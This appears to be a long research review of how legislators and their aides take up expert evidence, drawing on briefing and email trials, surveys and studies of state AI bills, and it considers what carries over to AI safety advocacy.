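Staff at the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, run from Pennsylvania State University, first ask a congressional office what it is working on and what it needs to know, rather than picking a bill or a message in advance. They then assemble a small team of researchers on that subject, train them in how Congress works and in the rules on lobbying, and arrange meetings. The researchers can supply fact sheets, speak at briefings, testify, or review a bill's wording, but they do not lobby.

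In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021) tested this service in a randomized trial with 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers. The trial began in January 2019 and dealt only with child and family policy. Offices in the control group received publicly available research materials but no team.

Over the next six months the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation. Of these, 405 concerned children and families, and 108 of the 405 used research language. Crowley and colleagues report that 23% more offices in the collaboration group than in the control group introduced a bill with such language, and 21% fewer introduced one without it. The groups were equally likely to introduce any child and family bill. The percentages imply that 60 of 92 offices wrote at least one bill with research language. Assuming groups of equal size,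 the difference is about six offices if the 23% is relative, or about eleven if it is in percentage points.

This trial examined the text of bills, which Zelizer's two briefing experiments did not. It counted references to research, including calls for new studies, so a bill could qualify by citing good evidence for a bad policy. The trial therefore cannot show that the bills became better, or that they did what the researchers would have recommended.

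In the staff survey, aides in the collaboration group valued research 7% more highly as a way of understanding issues, but no more highly for designing a specific policy or defending a position already taken. This may disappoint briefers who hope to supply a clause for a bill, but it resembles many of Orpheus's meetings on AI, where aides came away interested but without a plan.

Research language may also help a bill advance. Crowley and Scott (2023) found that juvenile justice bills that mentioned a type of study, such as a randomized trial, were 65% more likely to pass out of committee. This is only a correlation, since a sponsor with capable staff is likely to be better both at documenting a bill and at getting it passed.

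The service does seem to produce specific questions. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* describes an earlier pilot in which ten congressional offices made 79 requests for briefs, speakers, analysis and similar help. *Bridging Public Health Research and State-Level Policy*, an account of the model's use in Texas, adds that the most common requests in the pilot were for reviews of ways to prevent a problem (37%) and summaries of its causes (23%).

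### Local figures, costs and personal stories by email

Email trials can cover far more legislators than meetings can, but most of them measure little beyond attention. In spring 2021, Purtle, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Partisan differences in the effects of economic evidence and local data*, emailed 6,509 state legislators about child maltreatment and other childhood adversity. One group received figures for their own state together with an estimate of what maltreatment costs the state's public services. A second received the state figures without the costs, and a third received national figures only. These are the shares of offices that opened the first email:

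| Content | All | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State figures and costs | 22.8% | 28.4% | 17.4% |
| State figures only | 14.9% | about 19% | 11.3% |
| National figures only | 18.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |

The cost estimate seems to have attracted Democrats and made no difference to Republicans. A survey had suggested the opposite, because Republican legislators were especially likely to say that economic evidence and local data mattered to them. Republicans also responded less well to state figures without costs than to national ones. This could be read as motivated reasoning, with legislators avoiding emails about child abuse in their own state.

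The design does not support so much interpretation. To stop legislators in the same state from comparing different versions, Purtle and colleagues assigned each state a single version of the email, so they had 50 units instead of 6,509. Once they accounted for this, the cost estimate had no statistically significant effect on opening rates. In every analysis, the content made no difference to how many offices clicked through to the policy brief or asked for a consultation. About 3% clicked through after the first email, and the two emails together led to 38 consultation requests, about one for every 330 emails delivered. Compared with state figures alone, the cost estimate made legislators more likely to mention child maltreatment in social media posts and newsletters, but less likely to mention adverse childhood experiences by name.

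If about 3% of control offices clicked in the AI email experiment too, the 28% increase in clicks from expert information would be about 20 more from 2,400 offices.

The effect of including a personal story in an email seems to depend on whose story it is. Elizabeth Long and colleagues at Penn State ran five randomized trials of emails about substance use research, with 5,946 to 11,212 emails in each (Brennen, 2025, *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*). Recipients clicked on the fact sheet significantly more often when senders described their own experience of substance use, or their reasons for studying it, than when the email had no story. When senders told someone else's story, recipients opened, answered and clicked less. Long suspects that telling someone else's story seems inauthentic.

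This fits poorly with the narrative result on AI, because the story of Robert Williams was also someone else's. The results may differ because Long's control emails offered a fact sheet on the subject, while the control emails on AI offered only background on a think tank. They may also differ because Long's team wrote to legislators already known as champions of the issue, who perhaps needed no story to interest them. Her team also tested the two kinds of story in separate trials, not directly against each other.

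*Nudging policymakers on gendered impacts of policy* reports a pre-registered experiment in Canada's Northwest Territories in which adding personal stories to a briefing invitation did not increase policymakers' attendance. The group whose invitation had no stories was more likely to attend, though floods during the study kept some elected officials away and may explain part of the difference. The article also notes that few earlier studies that favoured stories had registered their hypotheses in advance, so unsuccessful experiments may have gone unpublished.

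The best format probably varies with the reader. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers*, a systematic review from 2020, describes a test of four styles of policy brief in which legislative staff preferred a brief built around a story and legislators preferred one built around data. Jessica Pugel, who has studied how state legislators engage with email, gives similar advice in COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* (2021), where she recommends finding out what readers care about and writing for that. A trial that averages results across staff and legislators could show no effect for an email that staff liked and legislators found dull.

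Emailing research to legislators can occasionally change what they say in public. For *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (2023), Scott, Collier and colleagues emailed state legislators fact sheets on COVID-19. Members of health committees, who were already posting about the pandemic on social media, went on to use 24% more research language in their posts about it.

### What should carry over to AI safety

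The largest difference between the bills in these experiments and AI safety bills is how much opposition they face. None of the 579 lobbyists registered in Zelizer's state represented veterans, and only one of his 16 bills drew any votes against it. That was the flawed bill, and a single critical briefing seems to have reduced its support even after its sponsor had fixed it. Technology companies have hundreds of lobbyists who can give critical briefings. None of these trials shows what happens when a legislator hears from both sides, so a gain of five points is probably optimistic for a bill that the industry opposes.

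In Zelizer's model, a briefing wins support by making a bill's effects easier to predict. A briefer can do that for an AI bill by explaining, for instance, which companies would have to report a dangerous incident and what reporting would cost them. Nobody can do the same for the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, because experts' estimates differ widely. A legislator might leave an honest briefing on that question less certain than before. Zelizer's result should therefore carry over better to briefings about a bill than to briefings about the risk itself, which most campaigners have been giving.

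Advocates can't use some of the material from these trials to describe harms that haven't happened yet. Purtle's team could multiply recorded cases of maltreatment by an estimated cost per case, but human extinction has no recorded cases, and no sender can describe it from experience. An AI researcher can still explain why they became worried enough to change what they work on, and Long's successful emails included stories of that kind. It would be easy to test whether such stories also work in emails about AI safety.

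The party difference in Purtle's trial is the result least likely to transfer to AI safety. Democrats were already more active on childhood adversity and knew more about it, whereas the parties have fewer settled positions to defend on AI safety. That should make cross-party discussion more productive for now. The booster-seat bill suggests that legislators may abandon a position they formed in a quiet meeting at the first organized complaint from voters, and voters are beginning to complain about AI.

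Cue-taking among legislators should carry over fairly well to AI safety. Zelizer expects less of it on prominent issues, where legislators have better information of their own. AI is prominent, but AI bills are full of obscure clauses that few legislators can judge for themselves. Members may turn to a colleague with scientific training or one in the next room, and either could pass on a company's view as easily as a safety researcher's. Officemates in Zelizer's study belonged to the same party, so a briefer who wants cues to spread widely would need to persuade at least one trusted member on each side.

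Researchers could test most of this by repeating Zelizer's first experiment with AI bills, adding a short questionnaire about beliefs and a second visitor who argues the opposite case. The 1,500 AI bills of the 2026 session average about 30 per state, and Zelizer needed only 16 bills.

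## Surveys and interviews on which experts legislators listen to

The email and briefing experiments tested what a briefer should say more thoroughly than who should say it. Every AI email came from the same think tank, and Zelizer's comparison between himself and a veterans' advocate was too small to be conclusive. Researchers have also asked legislators and their aides whom they listen to. The answers call for some caution, because people may describe how they ought to behave rather than how they do. Most of the answers also concern AI policy in general or science policy as a whole, not catastrophic risk.

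### How state legislators ranked seven sources

Either a legislator or an aide could answer the survey that Jacobson and colleagues sent out after the AI email experiment. The 129 offices that took part, from 44 states, ranked seven sources by how important it is for policymakers to listen to them about AI. Jacobson and colleagues do not publish the full order, but they report how the parties differed on AI policy in general:

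| Source | Party that ranked it higher | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private companies | Republicans, by one standard deviation | below 0.001 |
| Members of the public | Republicans | 0.03 |
| International bodies, such as the UN | Democrats | below 0.001 |
| Academic researchers and think tanks | Democrats | 0.05 |
| The federal government | Democrats | 0.06 |
| Civil society and advocacy groups | No difference reported | |
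| The media | No difference reported | |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if the parties did not really differ. Academics came second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans.

When the offices ranked the same sources for two narrower areas, the parties agreed about academics, placing them second on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competitiveness. This agreement and some of Jacobson and colleagues' case studies of state bills support their view that academics can help keep AI policy bipartisan.

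Because respondents had to rank the sources, a Republican who ranked companies first pushed academics down a place, even without thinking any less of them. This alone could explain why academics came third instead of second. The option for academics also combined university researchers with think tanks, and legislators may trust the two very differently. A campaign group such as ControlAI would belong under civil society and advocacy groups, so the academics' ranking may not apply to it.

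Legislators who were willing to listen to outside experts did not always support legislation to increase government capacity and expertise in AI. Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support it. They were also less likely to prefer formal regulation to lighter oversight (38%, compared with 67% of Democrats). Support for requiring companies to carry out risk assessments of certain AI products was 45% overall and did not differ significantly by party. A Republican legislator could therefore welcome a professor's advice on a risk-assessment bill but oppose a bill to expand AI expertise within government.

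### How much 129 answers can show

Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators. The respondents otherwise resembled legislators overall in sex, chamber and time in office. But the response rate was 2%, so the offices that answered could still have had unusual opinions. The invitation came from university researchers and concerned AI, so offices that distrusted academics or had no interest in AI had good reason to ignore it. The survey therefore probably overstates how highly legislators regard academics. If distrustful Republicans were the most likely to ignore the invitation, the survey also understates the gap between the parties.

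No legislators from California, Texas, New Jersey, Delaware, Indiana or Nevada answered the survey. Some of these absences could easily be chance, since California's 120 legislators would have produced only about two answers at the overall response rate. California's absence is still a serious gap for anyone interested in AI companies, because many of them have their headquarters there.

The party comparisons are also imprecise because the sample was small, with roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. The p-value of 0.002 implies a margin of error of about 20 points for the 31-point gap, so the true gap could be anywhere from 11 to 51 points.

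The parties may not agree about academics as much as the survey suggests. Even if every office answered the question, a sample of this size could have missed a party gap of almost 0.4 standard deviations on ethical questions. The general gap, which Jacobson and colleagues treat as a real difference, was probably about that size. The survey therefore cannot clearly show that the parties agree more about academics on specific questions than they do in general. Seven sources and three rankings also allow 21 comparisons, of which one would be expected to reach a p-value of 0.05 by chance. The party difference over companies is much too large to dismiss as chance.

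### When legislators use research

Interviews can show why legislators trust one source over another. Karen and Bret Bogenschneider describe one such study, *Empirical evidence from state legislators* (2020), in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. The interviews, which were not about AI, were with 123 legislators in Indiana and Wisconsin, 32 colleagues those legislators named as exemplary users of research, and 13 others such as governors and heads of lobbying firms. The response rates were 60%, 84% and 100% respectively, far higher than the AI survey's.

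Legislators said that research mattered most on new or technical issues, especially when they had not taken a position. One Republican estimated that technical issues with little media coverage, such as property tax assessment, make up about 80% of the agenda. Research mattered least on moral questions such as reproductive rights, on disputes about the role of government, and on bills driven by a personal tragedy. Another Republican said that when a bill is named after someone, "you know research is screwed."

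AI safety fits both descriptions. It is new and technical, and many legislators have no settled position on it, but a bill to restrict AI companies quickly raises the question of how far government should interfere in business. Legislators may therefore be open to evidence about how AI systems fail but much less open to evidence about what the law should do.

The remark about named bills also complicates the Schiffs' finding that a story attracted at least as many clicks as a fact sheet. A story about one victim might get a legislator's attention but make colleagues less likely to consider research when they debate the bill. Neither study followed the same legislators through both stages.

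Members of the minority party turned to research more often, because they had little power beyond winning arguments. Legislators who wanted a reputation as the chamber's expert on a subject used it too. The Bogenschneiders also found that research had more influence early on and in committee, before members had taken positions. These are good reasons to brief a minority member of a technology committee before anyone has drafted a bill, though that member will usually need majority support to pass one.

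Legislators judged research more by its source than by its methods. They looked for sources with a reputation for being reliable and nonpartisan, and complained that nonpartisan research was hard to find. *Putting meat on the bones of data* (Day, 2023) reports that legislators prefer rigorous studies and dismiss politically motivated ones as "party research". These findings are compatible because a legislator who values rigour but has no time to check a study's methods has to judge it by its source.

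Legislators also need evidence that their opponents will accept, because bills usually pass through negotiation. The warning that opens ControlAI's briefings may help because heads of AI companies signed it, so a colleague who distrusts campaigners cannot easily dismiss it as hostility to the industry.

### Legislators with science training

Legislators often trust colleagues with science training on technical subjects, but few legislators have such training. Researchers at Rutgers University maintain a database of state legislators with a background in science, engineering or healthcare. According to New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025), the number of these legislators fell from 309 in September 2024 to 231 in March 2025, or from 4.09% of all state legislators to 3.07%.

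The fall of 25% is doubtful, because the separate counts show a much smaller one:

| Background | September 2024 | March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 211 | 193 |
| Science | 74 | 72 |
| Engineering | 26 | 22 |
| Sum of the three | 311 | 287 |
| Published total | 309 | 231 |

The breakdown by sex contains only 137 healthcare professionals, 56 fewer than the 193 in the table, and the lab lists 57 people as "other healthcare professionals". The published total may have left out most of that group, in which case the real decline was about 7%. Legislators with more than one background could also explain the discrepancy, but only if they were far more common in 2025 than in 2024.

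The number of scientists and engineers, which fell from 100 to 94, is the more useful figure for AI. That is fewer than two per state on average, and many of them trained in subjects such as biology or chemistry. South Dakota, Wyoming, Idaho, Alabama, Arkansas and West Virginia had none. Idaho and Alabama had still been among the first states to pass AI measures, so a legislature can probably act on AI without a scientist among its members, although both legislatures may have had different members then.

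Raw counts can mislead a briefer because legislatures differ in size. In the database, New Hampshire has the most legislators with a background in science, engineering or healthcare, at 20, but they make up only about 5% of its unusually large legislature. California's 14 make up about 12%.

New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a Rutgers project to test whether these legislators can spread evidence about AI. The researchers planned to send them policy briefs and then follow their bills, committee work, press releases and social media posts. This would cover several stages of uptake, from engagement to bill text. It would not show the effect of the briefs unless the researchers also followed similar legislators who had not received them, because legislators with STEM backgrounds may take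 more interest in AI anyway.

The Eagleton Institute of Politics' *Actionable AI Insights for State Leaders* describes a tool the group has since produced, which sorts AI bills by policy issue and matches them to a catalogue of AI risks. The New Jersey State Policy Lab also lists a follow-up report on AI readiness and scientific expertise in legislatures. Neither announcement includes a result on how science-trained legislators responded to the briefs.

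### Years in office and technical background

The Bogenschneiders describe legislators who specialize in a subject, become the person colleagues go to for advice, and read research in depth to protect that reputation. Becoming a specialist takes time in office and does not require a degree. A former teacher who has spent ten years on a technology committee may understand an AI bill better than a first-term legislator who trained as a chemist.

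Technical training may affect how a legislator handles unfamiliar evidence. A physicist who went into policymaking argues in *A Culture of Science-Informed Governance* (Issues in Science and Technology) that scientific training teaches people to break a problem into parts, evaluate sources and change their minds when the facts are against them. This is plausible, but it flatters people with scientific training, and the physicist is one of them.

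None of these studies separates the effect of long service from that of technical training. Jacobson and colleagues asked respondents how long they had served but report no results by years in office. A proper comparison would need newcomers and veterans both with and without technical training, and enough of them would be hard to find. *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that newcomers make up more than a fifth of legislators after elections in even-numbered years. If the same share applied to the 94 scientists and engineers, only about 19 of them nationwide would be newcomers.

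The interviews suggest that newcomers are probably easier to persuade, because research has more influence on people who have not taken a position. Veterans are probably more useful once persuaded, because colleagues already follow them. Both are inferences from interviews on other subjects, so they are too weak to justify ruling anyone out.

### How staff filter, translate and recommend

Kirshenbaum (2024), in *Exploring the Self-Perceived Role of Senior Legislative Staffers in Decision-Making*, describes a 1985 model in which information passes from an outside messenger to staff, then to legislators who specialize in the subject, and then to the rest of the chamber. An aide who loses interest can therefore stop the information before it reaches any legislator.

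Kirshenbaum, a scientist who has worked in the US Senate, interviewed 30 congressional chiefs of staff, legislative directors and legislative assistants about science policy. She summarizes the results in *“R&D” Means Something Different on Capitol Hill*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Nearly all the staffers gave priority to party leaders, committee staff and lobbyists over universities, think tanks and nonprofits. None would call a scientist first with a question about science.

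This seems to contradict the state survey, in which academics came second or third. The results differ partly because Jacobson and colleagues asked whom policymakers should listen to, while Kirshenbaum asked aides where they actually turn. The survey's seven options also left out party leaders, committee staff and fellow legislators, so academics could come second on that list and still rank well below those groups. That does not explain why the aides also put lobbyists ahead of academics. Kirshenbaum's evidence is closer to actual behaviour, but she recruited many of her interviewees through personal connections and the interviews were not about AI.

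Aides have to filter visitors because so many claim to have an emergency. One legislative assistant told Kirshenbaum that visitors describe crises all day and are not telling the truth 95% of the time. A stranger who warns of human extinction can easily sound like another of these visitors.

Experienced aides turn to people they already trust, including friends of friends. Newer aides more often use internet searches or the Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with nonpartisan analysis. A briefer might therefore reach a veteran through an introduction from a former colleague, and a newcomer through a clear public document that appears in search results. Aides are 27 years old on average, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026), so many are newcomers.

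Once a briefing passes screening, an aide has to put it in terms the office can use. One Republican aide complained to Kirshenbaum that data on paper does not always make the implications clear. For an AI briefing, the implications might include which companies in the district a bill would affect, what the party leadership thinks of it, and whether the member has voted on something similar. Few outside experts can supply all of this, which is one reason a technically excellent briefing may have no effect.

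Some aides want new ideas even when they have no immediate use for them. In the William T. Grant Foundation's *Conceptual Use of Research Evidence May Be More Common Than You Think*, researchers who studied childhood obesity policy describe a congressional aide who received more research than she could handle. She looked for more mainly to bring her team a new perspective. An outside observer would probably see no sign of this kind of uptake.

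The legislatures of California, Idaho, Missouri, West Virginia and several other states have taken on scientists, doctors and engineers as fellows, usually for a year, to explain technical information to members and committees. A fellow can tell an aide whether a briefer's claims are sound, so briefers with sound claims have reason to welcome one. Because the term is short, a fellow may leave just as colleagues have learned to trust them.

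Congress relies more on permanent nonpartisan agencies. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reports that aides of all ideologies trust these agencies. Aides could extend some of that trust to a briefer whose findings appear in an agency report. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* quotes an expert who says that Congress could make these agencies as large as it likes but does not seem to want to.

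Finally, aides recommend what the member should do, including how to vote. Kirshenbaum's interviewees stressed that they work for one side, even on issues that are not partisan. An aide may therefore believe a briefer and still advise against the bill. Aides from both parties also complained that scientists mostly visit Democrats. The Republican preference for companies could partly reflect who visits, though a survey of rankings cannot test that.

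### What surveys since ChatGPT add

Officials' opinions seem to have moved quickly after the release of ChatGPT. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% overall and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The increase among Republicans was several times larger than the effect of Zelizer's briefings on cosponsorship. Agreeing with a general statement is easier than cosponsoring a bill, but the comparison suggests that a briefer's results may depend heavily on what has been in the news.

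Officials from the two parties had similar expectations about most of AI's risks and benefits but differed more over policy. If state and federal legislators are like these officials, a briefing could convince members of both parties that a risk is serious and still leave them divided over a bill. In the survey, 52% of officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed.

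British legislators were no more confident. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports a YouGov poll of 108 MPs in May 2023, in which 23% felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. Many of them were replaced at the 2024 general election.

Most legislators had probably used AI by 2026, but this had not settled their views on regulating it. Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports an anonymous poll answered by 40 Ohio legislators in March. Among Democrats, 73% wanted federal regulation and 20% were undecided. Republicans were more divided, with 40% for state regulation, 28% for federal, 24% undecided and 8% against any regulation. These percentages fit a sample of 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, in which each Republican would account for four percentage points.

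Congressional aides were less divided by party on a similar question. HillFaith's *Most Congressional Aides Want Fed/State Mix of AI Regs* describes a survey in which 57% of aides favoured a combination of federal and state regulation, with almost no difference between Republicans and Democrats. HillFaith does not give the number of respondents. If the result is right, aides may be easier to approach across party lines than the members they work for.

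In a much larger survey, the consultancy Penta Group polled 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies between February and April 2026. Its *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* reports that 51% ranked AI among their top three issues, more than any other subject on the list. Getting policymakers to pay attention to AI is therefore no longer the main obstacle in Washington, although their interest could be in jobs, data centres or competition with China rather than safety.

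None of these surveys reports whom legislators would trust on the risk of extinction or loss of control. Jacobson and colleagues came closest by asking about autonomous weapons, and 65% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. Much of that gap probably comes from the parties' existing views on defence, so it is a poor guide to how they would divide over superintelligence.

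Many policymakers in Washington consult chatbots, as some Kansas lawmakers do. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) reports from the same survey of 2,060 people that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI daily (69% against 57%) and to find it helpful in forming a view (30% against 23%). Chatbots may therefore give people who brief legislators another way to reach some Republican offices that rank academics lower, if the research is public and easy for chatbots to find.

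Aides also use chatbots to prepare hearing questions and draft amendments, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a chatbot's answer into the public record on a defence bill with the time stamp still attached. An aide who uses a chatbot can check a briefer's claims within minutes of the meeting, so it would be sensible for briefers to test beforehand how popular chatbots respond to those claims.

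## Statistical studies of legislative capacity, expert witnesses and AI bills

Political scientists have used the public record of bills, votes and committee hearings to study which states legislate on AI and when members of Congress turn to experts. This record covers far more legislators than the surveys and does not rely on their own accounts, but the patterns in it can have several explanations. These studies concern AI policy in general or the work of Congress on all subjects, not catastrophic risk specifically.

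### Professionalism and the first state AI laws

*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examines why some states legislated on AI before others. It starts from NCSL's list of 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. The main model estimates how a state's chance of passing its first AI law in a given year varies with 15 characteristics of the state and the year. States drop out of the data after passing their first law. Of two further models, one allows a state to pass several laws and the other predicts which legislatures propose AI bills.

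Legislative professionalism was one of the 15 characteristics. Parinandi and colleagues thought professional legislatures might cope better with a technical subject, but found no clear sign of it.

| Characteristic | Passing an AI law | Proposing an AI bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher unemployment | Less likely | Less likely |
| Higher inflation | Less likely | Less likely |
| Democrats control the whole state government | More likely (weak evidence) | No clear link |
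| Higher vote for Donald Trump | No clear link | Less likely |
| Legislature's average ideology | No clear link | No clear link |
| Legislative professionalism | No clear link | No clear link |

This is weak evidence that professionalism makes no difference. The model uses 15 characteristics to explain at most 27 laws, which is fewer than two laws per characteristic. A common rule of thumb is about ten, so the model could easily have missed a sizeable effect. It also holds constant the number of AI bills a state has already introduced. If staff help members write early bills, and those bills make a later law more likely, then holding them constant removes part of the effect the model is meant to measure.

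The economic results need as much caution. Parinandi and colleagues used the national inflation rate, which is the same for all 50 states in a given year, so the inflation result compares only about six years. They also suggest that legislators avoid AI when jobs are scarce because voters see it as a threat to employment. But one of the years studied was 2020, when unemployment jumped and many legislatures cut their sessions short because of the pandemic. The shorter sessions could have reduced the number of AI laws passed, whatever legislators thought about jobs.

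### Party differences in votes on AI bills

Parinandi and colleagues also examined more than 1,700 individual votes on AI bills. They separated consumer protection bills, such as limits on facial recognition, from the rest, which mostly promoted economic development. Republicans were 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for a consumer protection bill. The parties did not differ consistently on the other bills.

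The predicted chance of a Republican voting for a consumer protection bill was 84%, compared with 99.8% for a Democrat. These figures come mainly from final votes, which leaders rarely hold on bills they expect to fail, so the real disagreement was probably larger. The parties also voted less alike over time. AI votes divided them less than the average vote did in the early years, but slightly more by 2022.

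This is consistent with the AI email experiment. Offices of both parties were equally willing to click on an email about ethics, but clicking did not commit them to a bill.

Members of the committee responsible for a consumer protection bill were also more likely to vote for it. They may have learned something from hearings and briefings that their colleagues missed. They may also have joined the committee because they already cared about the subject, and committees tend to advance bills that their members like.

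### New York's bills and Texas's laws

Simple counts of bills make professionalism look more important. Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, ranked 43 states by the Squire index of legislative professionalism and counted their AI bills in the 2023 and 2024 sessions. California, New York and Massachusetts had highly professional legislatures and many AI bills, while North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho had less professional legislatures and one bill each. But Virginia ranked 33rd for professionalism and fifth for AI bills, and New Jersey ranked sixth for professionalism and 13th for AI bills.

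A state can introduce many bills and pass few of them. Dawson, Desouza and colleagues (2025), in *How different states are approaching AI*, a Brookings Institution analysis, counted 260 AI measures introduced in the 2025 sessions, of which 22 had passed by 27 June. New York introduced the most, but Texas passed the most. The news site PYMNTS gives the figures for both states:

| | New York | Texas | All states |
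| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduced | 36 | 15 | 260 |
| Passed | 2 | 4 | 22 |
| Share passed | 6% | 27% | 8% |

These numbers are small, and the date of the count favoured Texas. Its legislature had finished its regular session and its governor could no longer veto bills, whereas New York's governor could still sign bills until December. But the contrast also appears in a broader count for 2025. According to AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later*, New York considered 76 bills in the five most common subject areas and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41.

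The same gap between activity and results appears between the parties. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) counted 1,065 AI bills, of which 448 were in states that Donald Trump won in 2024. That is an average of about 14 bills in each of his 31 states, compared with 32 in each of the other 19. Yet the Trump states together signed more AI bills into law despite starting with fewer, although the group also contains more states.

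Some subjects are much easier to legislate on than others. Dawson and colleagues found that six of 13 bills on AI in employment had become law by late June, but none of the 53 on sexual imagery had. The number of bills introduced is therefore a poor measure of a briefer's success, especially in New York.

### Wealth, politics and the missing measure of staff

Two later Brookings studies used qualitative comparative analysis to find combinations of conditions that states with many or few AI bills had in common. The method can show, for instance, whether rich states with Democratic governors tend to produce many bills. It does not estimate the average effect of each condition.

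Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, applied it to 385 bills from 2025. They found two combinations that led to many bills: a younger population with a Democratic-leaning electorate, and high income with a Democratic governor. New York, California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both. Republican-leaning electorates were associated with few bills, as were older populations combined with low incomes. The researchers conclude that some states lack the capacity to legislate on AI and others lack the political will.

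This model measures capacity by the state's wealth, not its legislature's staff, and the two can differ greatly. New Hampshire and Wyoming introduced few bills on AI transparency. Under the model, this is because they are rich states whose Republican governors gave the subject a low priority. But both also have legislatures among the five least professional in the country. A shortage of aides would explain the result equally well, and would give outside experts more reason to offer help with drafting.

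The analysis also lists Virginia among states with Republican governors in one result and among states with Democratic governors in another, though a Republican held the office throughout 2025. With only 50 states and several conditions, one misclassified state can change which combinations appear to matter.

Denford and colleagues suggest that transparency bills may depend more than others on policy entrepreneurs, because few combinations of conditions explain where legislators introduce them. That would be encouraging for briefers, but the introductions that the model does not explain could also be due to chance.

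*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, examined which bills pass. By October 2025, states had passed 44 of 114 bills on AI governance (39%), many of them about government's own use of AI, but only 15.5% of bills on transparency and trust. Bills tended not to pass in states with weak business conditions or few highly educated and technical workers. The researchers attribute this to legislators there having fewer local experts to consult and hearing less expert testimony, though they measured neither consultation nor testimony. If they are right, an outside briefer would be most useful in those states.

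Richer and better-educated states also had more failed bills and higher failure rates. The researchers suggest that these states attempt more ambitious laws, which attract more opposition. The count of failures is doubtful, though, because only six of the 114 governance bills were neither passed nor still active. Bills that a committee has abandoned may count as active, which would make failure look rarer in states where bills carry over from one year to the next.

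### Why these comparisons cannot isolate capacity

As in the email experiment, more professional legislatures tend to be in wealthier states with more technology companies, and here party control is a further confounder. Democrats controlled six of the ten most professional legislatures in Langehennig's ranking and Republicans two, while Republicans controlled eight of the ten least professional. A statistical model can separate the effects of professionalism and party only by relying on exceptions such as Texas, Virginia and New Jersey, each of which is unusual in other ways. The Texas legislature, for example, holds a regular session only every other year.

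According to *Regulating AI* (2026), 31 states have assigned a committee to explore AI, and 18 of those committees have published reports. The paper also cites research in which states with such committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may have taught legislators enough to act. But a legislature that already intends to regulate AI is also more likely to set up a committee, in which case the experts who testify may only be helping with details.

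The email experiment, in which professional legislatures engaged more, seems to conflict with the result from Parinandi and colleagues. Timing cannot explain the difference, because the emails were sent during the period Parinandi and colleagues studied. The results probably differ because the studies looked at different stages of uptake. Extra staff can help a legislature respond to more emails, but passing a law still requires a majority.

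Studying the same legislatures over time would be more informative. If a state doubled its legislative staff while its wealth and politics stayed much the same, researchers could compare its AI bills before and after with those of similar states. Nobody has published such a study of AI legislation.

### When members of Congress ask for research

Members of Congress can privately ask the Congressional Research Service (CRS) for reports. They have less reason to put on a show in a private request than in a hearing, so the reports are a useful sign of what members want to know. In *Problem Solving and the Demand for Expert Information in Congress*, Fagan and McGee (2020) compared the subjects of CRS reports from 1997 to 2017 with the problems that the public named as the country's most important. When an issue became salient, members asked for more expert information on it, even after the researchers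 accounted for what was already on the legislative agenda. Free Government Information's *Article from Legislative Studies Quarterly analyzes CRS reports* describes the relationship as consistent but short-term.

If AI follows this pattern, a briefer's best opportunity comes soon after the subject reaches the news, and it may not last. This is consistent with the large shift in local officials' opinions after the release of ChatGPT. But the study cannot show that public concern caused the requests, because a dramatic event can worry voters and legislators at the same time, and legislators who talk about a problem can increase public concern.

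Published reports also leave out the confidential memos that CRS writes for individual offices. A survey question about the single most important problem could miss much of the concern about AI, since many people worry about it without ranking it above the cost of living. *Congressional Research Service Reports* (Fagan, Jones and colleagues, 2025) extends the data only to 2021, a year before ChatGPT. The next few years of data would be a much better test for AI.

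An office that requests a report wants information, but not necessarily from a campaign group. Some of the extra demand probably goes only to the Congressional Research Service.

### Why academics may do best while an issue is new

In *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, Connor Dye theorizes that academics may have an advantage over other experts when Congress first takes up a subject. Universities reward researchers for original publications, whether or not politicians use them, so academics may be among the few people who have already studied the problem. Think tanks need to show their donors some influence, and federal agencies need political support for their budgets, so both have reason to wait until an issue is established. Academic work is slow and hard for legislators to read, so the advantage shrinks as other experts arrive with shorter and more convenient analyses.

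Dye tested this on about 61,000 congressional hearings from 1969 to 2021. He counted researchers from universities with very high research activity and left out administrators such as presidents and deans. To measure how new an issue was, he compared the official summary of each hearing with summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. He counted words that had never appeared before, such as "blockchain" in an early hearing on cryptocurrency, and measured how often the other words had appeared. He also used a language model to turn each summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that "global warming" and "climate change" would count as similar. The third measure is:

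Semantic distance = 1 − similarity to the average hearing on the topic in the previous five Congresses
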